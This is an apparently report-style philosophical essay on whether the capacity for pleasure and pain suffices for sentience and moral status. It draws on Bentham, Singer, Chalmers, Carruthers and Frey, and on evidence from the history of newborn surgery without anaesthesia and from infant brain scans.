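# Feeling-based accounts of sentience: whether wanting pleasure and avoiding pain is enough

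## What the account says and the argument for it

A feeling-based account of sentience holds that a being is sentient if it can have states that feel good or bad to it. The being does not have to put those states into words or think about them. A cat with a toothache is sentient because the toothache hurts, whether or not the cat can also think "I am in pain". Philosophers, animal welfare scientists and legislators use the idea to decide which creatures they owe consideration.

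The standard objection is that an animal can behave as if it wants pleasure and avoids pain without feeling anything. Reflexes and simple kinds of learning can make it seek out food and warmth and pull away from things that injure it. The account could claim that wanting pleasure and avoiding pain is enough to make a being sentient, or that behaviour that looks like this is enough to show that a being is sentient. How much the objection weakens the account depends on which claim is meant, and people often defend one while their critics attack the other.

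### A hand on a hot stove

When a cook touches a hot stove, the arm jerks back almost at once. The heat triggers nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. The nervous system then processes the signal and moves the muscles. The detection and processing of harmful stimuli is called nociception. The jerk is a reflex, a fixed response that needs no decision by the whole animal. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues point out in *The value of consciousness* (2025) that the hand moves before the burning feeling arrives, so the feeling cannot have caused the movement.

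When a cook touches a hot stove, it hurts. The burning is a felt state, meaning there is something it is like to be in it, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Much of what a body does, such as making red blood cells, is not felt. The burning also has valence, which is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a felt state. The next day the cook keeps away from the stove. This is learned avoidance, a change in behaviour that results from past harm and reduces future harm. The pain presumably helped cause the cook's avoidance, but DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, grants that an animal could in principle store a record of past harm and act on it by automatic association, without any pain. Finally, the cook may think "that really hurt", which is reflective thought, or thinking about one's own states. On a feeling-based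 account, the pain alone would have made the cook sentient.

Philosophers disagree about what the badness of the burn is. Some treat it as a raw quality of the experience. Others hold that the experience represents the burn as bad for the cook, or that it amounts to a command, roughly "less of this". If valence is a way of representing something as bad, a brain might represent the burn that way without anything being felt. So the definition must require both that the state has valence and that there is something it is like to be in it.

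### The narrow sense and the wide sense

DeGrazia uses "sentience" narrowly, for the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, thinks the word should cover any felt experience. He argues that sentience means feeling, and that seeing a colour or hearing a tone feels like something even when it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, a forthcoming chapter, doesn't use the word without a qualifier. He uses "affective sentience" for the narrow sense and "consciousness sentience" for the wide one.

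The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. The blob is sentient in the wide sense but not in the narrow sense, since nothing ever feels good or bad to it. Work on animal ethics and welfare mostly uses the narrow sense, and so does the rest of this report unless a source requires otherwise.

The choice between the two senses of "sentient" matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests. Any being that can feel pain is sentient in both senses, because pain is a felt experience with valence. The two senses differ only for beings that feel something but never anything good or bad.

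### From Bentham to the present

The usual starting point is a passage in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Bentham considered whether a difference in reason or speech could justify leaving animals to the mercy of their tormentors, and concluded that neither could. He observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old human infant. He added that even if this were false, the question that matters would still be "Can they suffer?"

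Bentham's statement of the account, the earliest well-known one, combined a low estimate of animals' powers of reflection with a firm claim about their pain. In the same passage he denied that animals anticipate future misery long in advance, as we do. He saw nothing wrong with killing them for food, because he thought a quick death at human hands left them no worse off than a natural one. But he could find no reason for allowing people to torment them.

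Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, turned Bentham's question into an argument. He wrote that the capacity to suffer or enjoy things is a prerequisite for having interests. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't harm its interests, because nothing he does can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented, because it will suffer if it is. Singer concluded that the limit of sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others", and that drawing the line at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour. He also held that similar suffering should count equally whoever has it, but someone can accept the boundary without accepting this further claim.

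In that essay, Singer called the word "sentience" a convenient but not strictly accurate shorthand. An online *Study Guide* to his book *Animal Liberation* quotes wording without this caveat, in which "sentience" means the capacity for pain or pleasure.

The account does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, a lecture at Harvard, discusses two recent defenders of the account who reject utilitarianism. Christine Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), draws on Kant to argue that human beings must treat every animal that has pleasant or painful experiences as an end in itself. Martha Nussbaum, in *Justice for Animals* (2023), holds that every creature with a point of view on the world and feelings of pain and pleasure should have the chance to flourish in its own way.

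Godfrey-Smith finds it odd that both theories are based on agency, the fact that animals choose and strive, yet protect only animals that feel. The restriction excludes plants, which also strive in a loose sense, but that alone doesn't justify it. Korsgaard's reason is that a creature has a good of its own in the morally interesting sense only if it perceives the world in valenced ways and acts accordingly. This is close to Singer's point about the stone, though Korsgaard reached it from a quite different starting point.

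### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the argument is roughly this:

1. A state that feels bad is bad for the one who is in it.
2. A state can feel bad without the one who is in it judging that it feels bad.
3. So a being that can have such states is sentient, whether or not it can think about them.
4. Things can go better or worse for such a being, so it has interests.
5. A being with interests has moral status: it matters morally for its own sake.

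Few people dispute that feeling bad is bad for the one who feels it. The claim that this needs no judgement is more contentious. The main opposition comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is felt only if its subject somehow represents itself as being in it. Moncoucy and colleagues partly agree with these theories. They hold that felt experience must involve some sensitivity to one's own sensations, a kind of "inner awareness", and they give this as a reason why a thermostat feels nothing. They don't think inner awareness has to be as elaborate as the thought "I am in pain", and they expect many animals to be sentient. But anyone who accepts their view must also establish that an animal has inner awareness before calling it sentient.

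If feeling bad needs no judgement, sentience follows by definition, in both the narrow and the wide sense. Moral status follows only with further assumptions. DeGrazia acknowledges assuming that interests are necessary and sufficient for moral status. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, sets out a similar argument using "sentient" in the wide sense and identifies the points people dispute. Some deny that a being must be conscious to have interests, since most theories of welfare count knowledge and achievement as good for those who have them. A computer can seemingly have knowledge, and a robot that beats the best human player at Go has achieved something. Others deny that being conscious is enough to have interests, because an experience can be completely neutral.

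One objection is about things that feel nothing, and the other is about things that feel nothing good or bad, so neither applies to a being that can suffer. Chalmers, the strongest critic of the narrow account discussed here, says he is confident that the capacity for pleasure and pain suffices for moral status.

Van der Deijl's other objection, to the word "capacity", does apply to the narrow account. He imagines Constanze, whom an illness has left conscious but stuck in a state that is neither good nor bad for her. If a cure existed, we would wrong her by withholding it, yet she has no capacity to feel good or bad right now. We could stretch the word to cover what she would be able to feel after treatment, but then a frozen embryo, which is not conscious, would have the capacity too. Van der Deijl concludes that what matters is having a level of welfare, and that every conscious being has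 one, even if it is zero. He considers the reply that Constanze keeps the capacity as long as the parts of her brain that produce good and bad feelings remain intact. That seems adequate for most real patients, but it would not cover somebody born without those parts.

### What sentience is and what would show it

*Do animals feel pain?* (1977), an extract from Singer's *Animal Liberation*, begins with the point that pain is a state of consciousness and nobody can observe anyone else's. Writhing, screaming or pulling one's hand away from a lighted cigarette "is not pain itself". The feeling-based account therefore involves two claims. The definition claim is that sentience is having felt states with valence. The evidence claim is that seeking rewards and avoiding harm shows that an animal has such states.

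The objection that reflexes and learning can mimic pain is a problem for defining sentience as seeking rewards and avoiding harm. A single thing that does both and feels nothing would be a counterexample, and the definition would no longer capture what Bentham was asking about. DeGrazia offers a possible example, a self-driving car, which aims to reach its destination intact but presumably does not care whether it gets there. If sentience is defined by feeling, the car is not sentient and the definition still holds. Such mimics do weaken the inference from behaviour to feeling, but only to the extent that they are common among the things we are trying to classify.

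A recent paper shows how easily the two get mixed up. In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) defines sentience as the capacity for "valenced responses", by which she means meaningful experiences of preference for beneficial conditions over harmful ones. Her basic case is bacteria that avoid toxins and swim towards nutrients, and she concludes that all living organisms are sentient to some degree. But in her table of minds, under awareness and consciousness, she lists bacteria as having "no subjective experience". She explains that at the lowest levels of life she uses such words for functional regulation, without implying that anything is felt.

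That is consistent as a stipulation, though the talk of "meaningful experiences" fits poorly with it. It also makes her basic case of sentience exactly what the mimicry objection describes, avoidance of harm with nothing felt. Feinberg classes single cells as sensing but non-sentient. The two agree that bacteria respond to their surroundings and feel nothing. They differ only in how they use the word "sentience", so no experiment could settle which of them is right. Learning that a crab has at least as much sentience as a bacterium, in a sense that does not involve feeling, does not help someone who wants to know whether it is wrong to boil the crab alive.

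Briffa (2026), in *Animal Sentience*, treats defining sentience and operationalising it (making it testable) as scientific issues with unresolved conceptual problems. For a feeling-based account, most of the difficulty is in the testing.

### How much a piece of behaviour tells

Behaviour can raise the probability that an animal feels something without proving it. Bayes's rule says by how much. It is easiest to state in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

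odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if felt) / P(behaviour if not felt)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the behaviour is in an animal that feels with how probable it is in an animal that does not. The figures in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. In every row, an observer starts out 20% confident that the animal is sentient.

| What the observer sees | P if felt | P if not felt | Ratio | New probability |
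|---|---|---|---|---|
| A withdrawal reflex | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | about 21% |
| No withdrawal reflex | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | about 5% |
| A more telling behaviour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | about 43% |
| No sign of the more telling behaviour | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 11% |

For the reflex, 0.25 × 1.04 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of about 21%. The observer has learned almost nothing, because feeling and unfeeling animals are both nearly certain to show the reflex. Although two in five feeling animals fail to show the more informative behaviour, seeing it raises the probability to 43%, because few unfeeling animals show it. The observer would learn more from seeing that an animal lacks the reflex than from seeing that it has it.

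The result also depends on the starting probability. Somebody who begins at 1% and sees the more telling behaviour ends up at about 3%, so two people can agree completely on what an experiment showed and still disagree about how likely the animal is to be sentient. Two behaviours with a ratio of 3 each would take the observer from 20% to 69%, but only if they are independent. If a single unfelt mechanism would produce both, the second adds little and the observer should stay close to 43%, the probability after seeing just one.

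DeGrazia lists six features, which researchers often call markers, to look for when judging whether an animal feels pain. The first two are nociception, or something like it, and a central nervous system with a suitable brain. He thinks both are necessary for a strong case but not sufficient. The other four are protection of injured body parts, learned avoidance, a response to painkillers (or the body's own opioid system), and trade-offs in which an animal puts up with something harmful to get something it needs, as when a thirsty rat crosses an electrified floor for water. He thinks the case is very strong for an animal with all six. He concedes that a creature with complicated enough unconscious processing could have all six and feel nothing, but he finds it more reasonable to believe that the creature feels pain.

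The judgement is fair, but its weak spot is the denominator of the fraction, the probability that the behaviour would occur without feeling. Estimating that probability requires observing what the body still does when nothing is felt. Such cases exist. For example, spinal cords can learn to avoid shocks after surgeons have cut them off from the brain, which bears directly on how strongly learned avoidance counts as evidence of feeling.

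### Would evolution produce pain behaviour anyway?

There is an argument that the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for all pain behaviour, however elaborate. Natural selection favours animals that get away from harm. An animal that recoils from a flame and nurses its wounds will tend to leave more offspring, whether or not it feels anything. Bacteria retreat from noxious chemicals for the same reason, and very few people conclude that they are in pain. Once we know that selection favours pain behaviour, we should expect to see it whether or not animals feel pain, so observing it shouldn't change our opinion about whether they do. Philosophers of science would say that evolution "screens off" the behaviour from the feeling.

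The argument works for pulling a hand off a hot stove, but it may not work for other behaviour. Selection would favour avoiding harm with or without feeling, but it does not follow that every way of avoiding harm is equally likely in both cases. Selection also has to work with the mechanisms a lineage has. If animals like us use feeling for the more flexible kinds of avoidance, then flexible avoidance in a related animal is evidence of feeling, even though another kind of creature might achieve it differently.

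Moncoucy and colleagues argue that animals like us rely on feelings because we have no way to look up how much an action will help us survive and reproduce. Thirst, for example, grows more unpleasant the longer an animal goes without water, which signals a problem and motivates the animal to drink. Because all sorts of goods and harms feel pleasant or unpleasant, the animal can also compare them, and rats will put up with cold to reach tastier food. A reflex might pull an animal away from a hot stove, but without pain the animal would have no reason to care about the stove next time. They admit that all of this could in principle happen without feeling, but they regard that as a mere logical possibility, or as something that would have required a different evolutionary history.

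They also note that animals that have feelings can pursue them for their own sake, even when this makes them less likely to survive. People bungee jump and eat badly because it feels good. Such behaviour is harder to explain by its benefits alone, though not impossible, since a reward system without feelings could misfire in the same way.

The reply works only if feeling has a function, or at least reliably accompanies whatever does, and nobody has shown either for animals in general. DeGrazia mostly leaves evolutionary considerations out of his case because there are many rival accounts of what consciousness is for, and he does not think anyone is well placed to choose between them. The claim that learning requires pain looks especially doubtful, since spinal cords can learn some responses without the brain.

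Singer's answer appeals to anatomy. In *Do Animals Feel Pain?* he points out that animals' nervous systems evolved as ours did, whereas a robot might be built to imitate human pain. The central features of our nervous system were in place before our ancestors diverged from those of other mammals. It would be strange if systems so alike in structure, origin and function produced pain in one species and no feeling in another. This seems right for mammals. It also explains why the evolutionary argument does not make us doubt that other people feel pain. Selection would have given them pain behaviour whether or not they felt anything, but we trust that behaviour because their brains are like ours. The argument is much weaker for crabs, because their nervous systems are organised very differently from ours, so the case that they feel pain has to depend more on their behaviour.

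### Conscious beings without pleasure or pain

So far the question has been whether good and bad feelings are enough. Chalmers argues that they are not necessary for moral status, and he calls the view that they are "near-obviously false".

Chalmers's case rests on imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, though his feel even less. A philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, thinks and acts, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It may still want to advance science or help its family because it judges these things to be important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that one should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human.

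He offers an argument for those who do not share the intuition, based on imagined humans whose feelings are all extremely faint. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between them and a Vulcan could matter so much. If they matter only a fraction as much, then actual people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wider one, which he finds monstrous too. A defender of the narrow view can reply consistently, if not very comfortably, that a being who loses its last faint feelings no longer has anything at stake, and that a small change can sometimes make a a real difference in kind.

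Smithies, who holds the narrow view, has several replies. One is that Vulcans do not really want anything, because to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure or satisfaction at getting it. Without desires, they would have no interests. Smithies borrows Warren Quinn's case of a man who has a brute urge to turn on every radio he passes, but does not want to hear the news or the music. Nobody would say this man has a good reason to turn on radios. Chalmers answers that Vulcans, unlike this man, act on judgements about what is worth doing, and he cites neuroscientists who separate wanting a reward from liking it. Smithies also suggests that we are confusing two ways of mattering. A forest matters because of what it does for others, and a Vulcan might matter in the same way. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if its death affected nobody else.

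Smithies responds with the case of a conscious blob on the ocean floor. If consciousness alone gave moral status, the blob would have it, although we can do nothing to make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is less sure about this case. He is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, and if he had to exclude it, he would require conscious thought, conscious agency or affect. Luke Roelofs proposes a compromise on which any conscious state that motivates a being is enough for moral status, which would include the Vulcans but not the blob. Godfrey-Smith doubts that a being as complex as a person, behaving in a fairly normal way, could lack affect as the Vulcans do.

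DeGrazia uses the example of a robot to reach the opposite verdict from Chalmers. The robot is conscious. It perceives, thinks and remembers, and it does what its makers built it to do, but it does not care whether it succeeds or whether anyone destroys it. DeGrazia says that this robot has no interests and no moral status. If it cared about its aims, so that it tended to feel frustrated when they failed and satisfied when they succeeded, he says it would be sentient and would have interests and moral status.

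Unlike the robot, which wants nothing, the Vulcan wants a great deal but feels nothing about it. On DeGrazia's understanding, caring about something involves a tendency to feel satisfaction and frustration, so a Vulcan as Chalmers describes one could not exist. They disagree mostly about whether a being can care about anything without being able to feel good or bad about it, and the trolley cases do not settle that. Even if Chalmers is right, his view would not show that suffering is not enough, because it would add beings to the moral circle without removing any.

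The difference between being conscious and being sentient may matter little in practice for animals. Chalmers thinks that affect is among the most primitive kinds of consciousness and that nearly every conscious animal will therefore have it, and he expects the difference to matter more for artificial systems. DeGrazia considers bees as possible real-life cases of creatures that are conscious but not sentient. The evidence he had in 2020 showed that bees navigate superbly and learn to avoid harm, but gave no clear sign that they protect their injuries. He guesses that bees are sentient if they are conscious at all, though he calls this highly speculative. A bee that cared about getting food home would do better than one that did not, and bees have had something like 100 million years to evolve this trait.

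## Newborn babies and feeling without reflective thought

Newborn babies cry and pull away when something injures them, but they cannot tell anyone that it hurts, and there is no sign that they can think "this hurts." If a mental state feels like something only when the person in it can think about it, then newborns feel no pain. Many doctors used to believe something close to this, and it affected how they operated on babies.

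### Surgery with little or no pain relief

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. One common operation closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts by itself after birth. Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, cite a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, which is a weak anaesthetic. These muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without relieving pain. A paralysed baby cannot cry or struggle, so its behaviour gave very little evidence of whether it was suffering.

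In *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988, first published 1987), Anand and Hickey set out the reasons doctors gave for doubting that newborns feel pain. Early studies of infant development had concluded that newborns respond to pinpricks without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which would make the responses something like reflexes. People also thought newborns could not interpret pain as adults do, because they might not remember it. And many of newborns' nerve fibres lack a full coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals.

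Newborns' lack of myelin and their inability to remember pain later are not good reasons to deny that they feel it. Anand and Hickey point out that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows a signal, and in a baby the signal has a shorter distance to travel. The argument from memory is worse, because a pain that someone will forget can still hurt at the time.

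People had long treated infants' expressions as reflexes. A historical review quoted in IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief* attributes this view partly to Darwin, who grouped children with animals as creatures whose emotional expressions were reflexes reinforced by habit. In *Infant Pain Denial*, Fernández-Fontecha (2025) traces the denial of infant pain from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics.

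Not every doctor who withheld anaesthesia believed that babies felt nothing. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988) attributes the practice to worries about side effects, and *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, adds that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. A doctor who thinks a drug might kill a baby can withhold it while suspecting that the baby is in severe pain. Doubts about infant pain presumably made that choice easier.

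### The fentanyl trial

*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) tested whether light anaesthesia did any harm. The trial included 16 preterm babies who needed surgery on the ductus arteriosus. All received nitrous oxide and curare, a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, at 10 micrograms per kilogram.

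The researchers measured the body's stress response to surgery. Signals from injured tissue reach the brain, which triggers the release of hormones such as adrenaline, and these make the body break down its stores of sugar, fat and protein for fuel. The babies who had no fentanyl showed significantly larger changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline, glucagon and several steroid hormones, and in blood glucose and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine also contained relatively more of a chemical that muscle releases as it breaks down. They had more circulatory and metabolic complications and, according to Yuki and colleagues, needed more ventilator support.

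The trial had only eight babies in each group, and the researchers said only that preventing the stress response "may be associated with" a better outcome. But Anand's Oxford thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia* (1985), describes this trial and two others, one of the anaesthetic gas halothane in 36 newborns having general surgery and one of high-dose fentanyl in 13 having heart surgery. In all three, the babies who received the stronger anaesthetic had a smaller stress response and were more stable afterwards. Doctors therefore had a good reason to change their practice whether or not newborns feel anything.

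The result is much weaker evidence that the babies felt anything. Surgery also provokes stress hormones in adults who are unconscious under a general anaesthetic, and opioids can reduce this response by blocking signals in the spinal cord and lower brain. The babies would therefore probably have produced a large stress response even if they had felt nothing, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. The trial did rule out one reason for denying that babies feel pain, the idea that a preterm baby's nervous system is too immature to register an operation at all.

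Anand and Hickey wrote that, strictly speaking, one should refer to nociceptive activity in newborns rather than pain, and that none of their data showed whether newborns experience this activity as older children and adults do. They still concluded that humane considerations should apply to babies as forcefully as to anyone else.

Some of the behaviour in their review is harder to dismiss as reflex. In one randomised study, 90% of babies circumcised without anaesthesia showed changes in behaviour that lasted more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such changes in babies given a local anaesthetic. A simple withdrawal reflex does not leave a baby irritable the next day. However, a local anaesthetic stops the injury signal before it reaches the spinal cord, so it prevents unfelt effects of the injury as well as felt ones.

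### What brain recordings add

Researchers can now look directly for activity in the cortex, which bears on the old claim that newborns respond without it. They usually do this during a heel lance, a routine prick to collect blood. The cortex responds to such procedures from about 28 weeks after the start of pregnancy, some three months before full term, but at first the response isn't specific to pain. In Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain*, a researcher from neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald's laboratory explains that a simple tap can set off a similar burst of activity in a premature baby. A wave more specific to pain, like the one seen in adults, tends to appear a few weeks before full term.

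Brain scans of full-term newborns show a response to pain that is even closer to that of adults. Goksan and colleagues found that almost every region active in adults during acute pain is also active in newborns, according to a summary in *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, the plan for a study of how mothers can soothe pain. According to the plan, this suggests that babies can experience the emotional side of pain in the same way as adults.

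Activity in the brain regions that respond to pain in adults can't show by itself that a baby is in pain. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that these regions also respond to striking but painless things, and that the amount of activity does not always match how much pain people report.

Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, studied when babies develop the brain connections that adults use for different aspects of pain. They compared scans of 372 babies, aged 26 to 42 weeks from the start of the pregnancy, with scans of 98 adults. They measured how closely activity was correlated between each pair of 12 brain regions. They then grouped the connections into a sensory network, which registers a pain's location and strength; an affective network, associated with its unpleasantness; and a cognitive network,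 associated with evaluating and controlling it.

| Network | When it reached adult levels | Connections at 40–42 weeks, compared with adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 34–36 weeks | 70% stronger, none weaker |
| Affective | 36–38 weeks | 40% stronger, 10% weaker |
| Cognitive | Average strength at 36–38 weeks, number of connections not by term | 20% stronger, 40% weaker |

Developing brains form too many connections and later prune them, so stronger connections do not mean a more mature brain. The babies were scanned while they slept, without any painful stimulus, so the scans show which connections were available, not what happens during pain. Only eight of the babies were younger than 32 weeks.

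By full term, connections in the affective network, which is associated with unpleasantness, are at roughly adult levels, while those in the cognitive network, which is associated with evaluation, are still incomplete. This difference matters for feeling-based accounts because, if pain can feel bad without reflective thought, a newborn is a good candidate for a being that feels pain as bad but can't reflect on it.

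Jones and colleagues are more sceptical. They say that newborns may not be consciously aware of a harmful stimulus, because the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is still poorly connected, and other researchers consider it necessary for conscious perception and self-report. But whether conscious perception requires it is disputed, and that dispute is closely related to the one about whether feeling needs thought. Someone who thinks that pain can be felt without being evaluated or reported will accept all of the data and reject the conclusion. The scans can't settle this disagreement, because how people interpret them depends on what they think consciousness requires.

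Doctors also lack a reliable brain measure of infant pain. Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, found 55 studies that had recorded, or planned to record, newborns' brain activity through the scalp during skin-breaking procedures. The typical study with usable details had recordings from 41 babies. Gunawan and colleagues conclude that researchers still have to establish the reliability, validity and interpretability of any such measure. They are pooling data from individual babies to try to do this for one measure.

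In a 2010 trial by Slater and colleagues, newborns given a little sugar solution before a heel lance grimaced less than newborns given water, but their brains' response to the lance was no smaller. Perhaps the sugar relieved the pain and the brain recording did not detect the relief, or the sugar reduced the grimacing without relieving the pain. There is no obvious way to tell which explanation is right without an independent way of finding out what the babies felt.

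### Why feeling might need thought

The argument that feeling requires thought starts from things people do without being aware of them. A driver absorbed in conversation may steer round bends and stop at red lights, then remember nothing of the last ten miles. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess what is there, they do far better than chance. In both cases the brain uses information to guide behaviour, apparently without the person feeling anything.

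So taking in information and acting on it can't be what makes a state felt. Higher-order theorists argue that someone who consciously sees a red light is also aware of seeing it, and that the blindsight patient lacks this awareness. They take being aware of a state to mean representing oneself as being in it, and conclude that a state is felt only if the mind represents itself this way.

The philosopher David Rosenthal, who developed the best-known version of the theory in the 1980s, holds that the representation is a thought, roughly "I am in this state". This does not lead to an endless regress, because the thought need not itself be conscious. The theory also offers an explanation for why a headache can seem to vanish during a good film and come back at the end. The state behind the headache may have lasted throughout, but on this theory it hurt only while the person was aware of it.

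The first half of this argument is hard to deny. If vision can guide behaviour without being felt, then a bodily state that makes an animal cry out and limp might not be felt either. The second half is weaker because the same cases can be explained in other ways. The driver may have seen the road consciously but not stored it in memory. In blindsight, nothing may be felt because visual information fails to reach the systems for memory, reasoning and planning, rather than because a thought about vision is missing.

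Researchers normally classify a state as conscious when the person reports it, and reporting a state requires representing oneself as being in it. The states they classify as conscious will therefore all involve self-representation, even if consciousness does not require it. Newborns cannot report what they feel, if they feel anything, so this method leaves them out.

### Carruthers on animals

Peter Carruthers drew the most notorious conclusion from this line of thought in *Brute Experience* (1989). He argued that an experience is conscious only if its owner can consciously think about it. Since very few animals, if any, can do this, he concluded that all anim（s' experiences, including their pains, are like those of the absent-minded driver. On this view, an injured dog's pain makes it yelp and lick the wound, but there is nothing it is like for the dog to be in pain. He added that such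 pains make no claim on our sympathy, and that people who are indifferent to the pains of farm animals deserve no criticism for it.

He later changed his mind in stages. In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999) he still thought that most animals feel nothing, but argued that they have desires, that frustrating those desires can harm them even if they feel nothing, and that they could therefore be proper objects of sympathy. By the time of *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he had given up the higher-order theory in favour of the global workspace theory. On this theory, a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, reasoning and decision-making, and no thought about the state is required.

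Carruthers argued in the 2019 book that there is often no fact of the matter about whether an animal has felt states. He thinks people understand what "felt" means from their own case, and that the concept doesn't determine whether it applies to a mind that shares only some of the relevant features of ours. He also thinks that little depends on the answer. He no longer holds that animals definitely feel nothing, but he has not adopted the feeling-based account or the view that animals definitely do feel.

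### Frey on wanting

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), R. G. Frey argued that a creature without language can't want anything. To want a Gutenberg Bible, for example, a book collector must believe that his collection lacks one, and Frey said this means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A creature without language can't believe that any sentence is true, so Frey concluded that it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires or interests that arise from desires. On his view, a dog may need water, but only in the sense that a tractor needs oil, which doesn't require desire.

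Frey considered the reply that a dog might have simple desires that involve no belief. He answered that the dog would have to be either aware or unaware of these desires. To be aware of them, it would need the kind of self-consciousness that he thought only language provides, and he thought it would be odd to say that all of an animal's desires are unconscious.

If Frey's argument worked, a hungry newborn would not want milk. Its weak point is the step from believing something to believing that a sentence is true. Someone who speaks only Portuguese can believe that it is raining without having any view about the English sentence "It is raining", so the belief is not about that sentence, and there is no clear reason why it must be about another one. Tom Regan added in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that on Frey's view nobody could learn a first language. Before a child knows any words,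 she has to notice and remember which things go with which words, and that already seems to involve having beliefs.

Frey's argument does not rule out pain. He did not deny that the more complex animals can have unpleasant sensations, only that this gave them interests. A defender of the feeling-based account can reply that a being with a toothache is badly off even if it has no beliefs about teeth. However, Frey's dilemma about simple desires assumes that an inner state must be an object of awareness to be conscious, and on that point he faces the same test as the higher-order theorists.

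### The argument from babies

The test is simple. If feeling requires reflective thought, newborns feel nothing. But newborns do feel pain. So feeling does not require reflective thought.

The argument is valid, so everything depends on how sure we can be that newborns feel pain. Suppose someone is 90% confident of it. The demanding theory, on which feeling needs reflective thought, implies that they don't (assuming that newborns cannot reflect), so this person can't consistently give the theory more than the remaining 10%. In general:

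P(demanding theory) ≤ 1 − P(newborns feel pain)

Confidence that newborns feel pain can't rest on their crying, since a baby might cry without feeling anything. The best evidence is the kind Singer used for other mammals. A newborn has the same kind of nervous system as an adult who feels pain, with pathways that reach the cortex and an affective network near adult levels, and it will grow into such an adult without any obvious break. This evidence is good for babies born at full term but much weaker for a baby born at 26 weeks, because Jones and colleagues found some affective connections missing from every baby they scanned before 32 weeks.

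The same question arises for some people with profound intellectual disabilities, who may never be able to think about their own states, and for people in the last stages of dementia, who may lose that ability. Dementia cases are useful because we can compare a patient's behaviour before and after the loss. A woman who used to wince and say that her hip hurt may still wince when a nurse moves it. She may have stopped feeling the pain when she lost the ability to think about it, but the only reason to think so is the theory that feeling requires such thought. However, we rarely know that such a patient has lost every simple form of self-awareness.

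Higher-order theorists can reply that the required representation is very simple. In 1993, Rocco Gennaro argued in response to Carruthers that a creature can be aware of its pain without a concept as sophisticated as "experience". Something like "this hurts" might be enough, and babies and many animals might be capable of that. Moncoucy and colleagues' "inner awareness" is a similar idea.

This reply may well rescue the higher-order theory, but only by dropping the requirement for reflective thought. A representation simple enough for a day-old baby is not reflective thought in any ordinary sense, and it would be hard to show that a cow lacks it. There is also little direct evidence that newborns have even this simple representation. The reply is weaker than it looks for some higher-order theorists, who locate the representation in the prefrontal cortex, the least mature part of the newborn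 brain.

Another option is to accept that newborns feel nothing. Carruthers was prepared to take this possibility seriously for young children as well as animals, and no experiment has yet refuted it. The awkward consequence is that pain would begin only when a child could first think about her own states, in infancy or later. As far as anyone can tell, her reactions to injury wouldn't change then, so her parents couldn't notice that injections had started to hurt. Doctors have been confident before that newborns feel no pain, because of poor arguments about myelin and memory. Their mistakes don't prove that babies feel pain, but anyone who now concludes that they don't needs a better-supported theory of consciousness than any we have.

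The remaining reply is that babies matter for other reasons. They will grow up, their parents love them, and untreated stress makes complications after surgery more likely. These are all true, so someone who holds the demanding theory need not approve of operating on babies without anaesthesia. This answers the charge that the theory has monstrous consequences, but the argument from babies rests on the claim that newborns feel pain, which could be true even if nobody had any duties to them. Nor do these reasons explain everything that doctors do. Doctors give morphine to newborns who have only hours to live, and so have no future to protect. They could be doing it for the parents, but they would presumably give the same dose to a baby whose parents had abandoned it, because they think the baby is in pain.

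## Headless frogs and spinal rats that avoid harm without a brain

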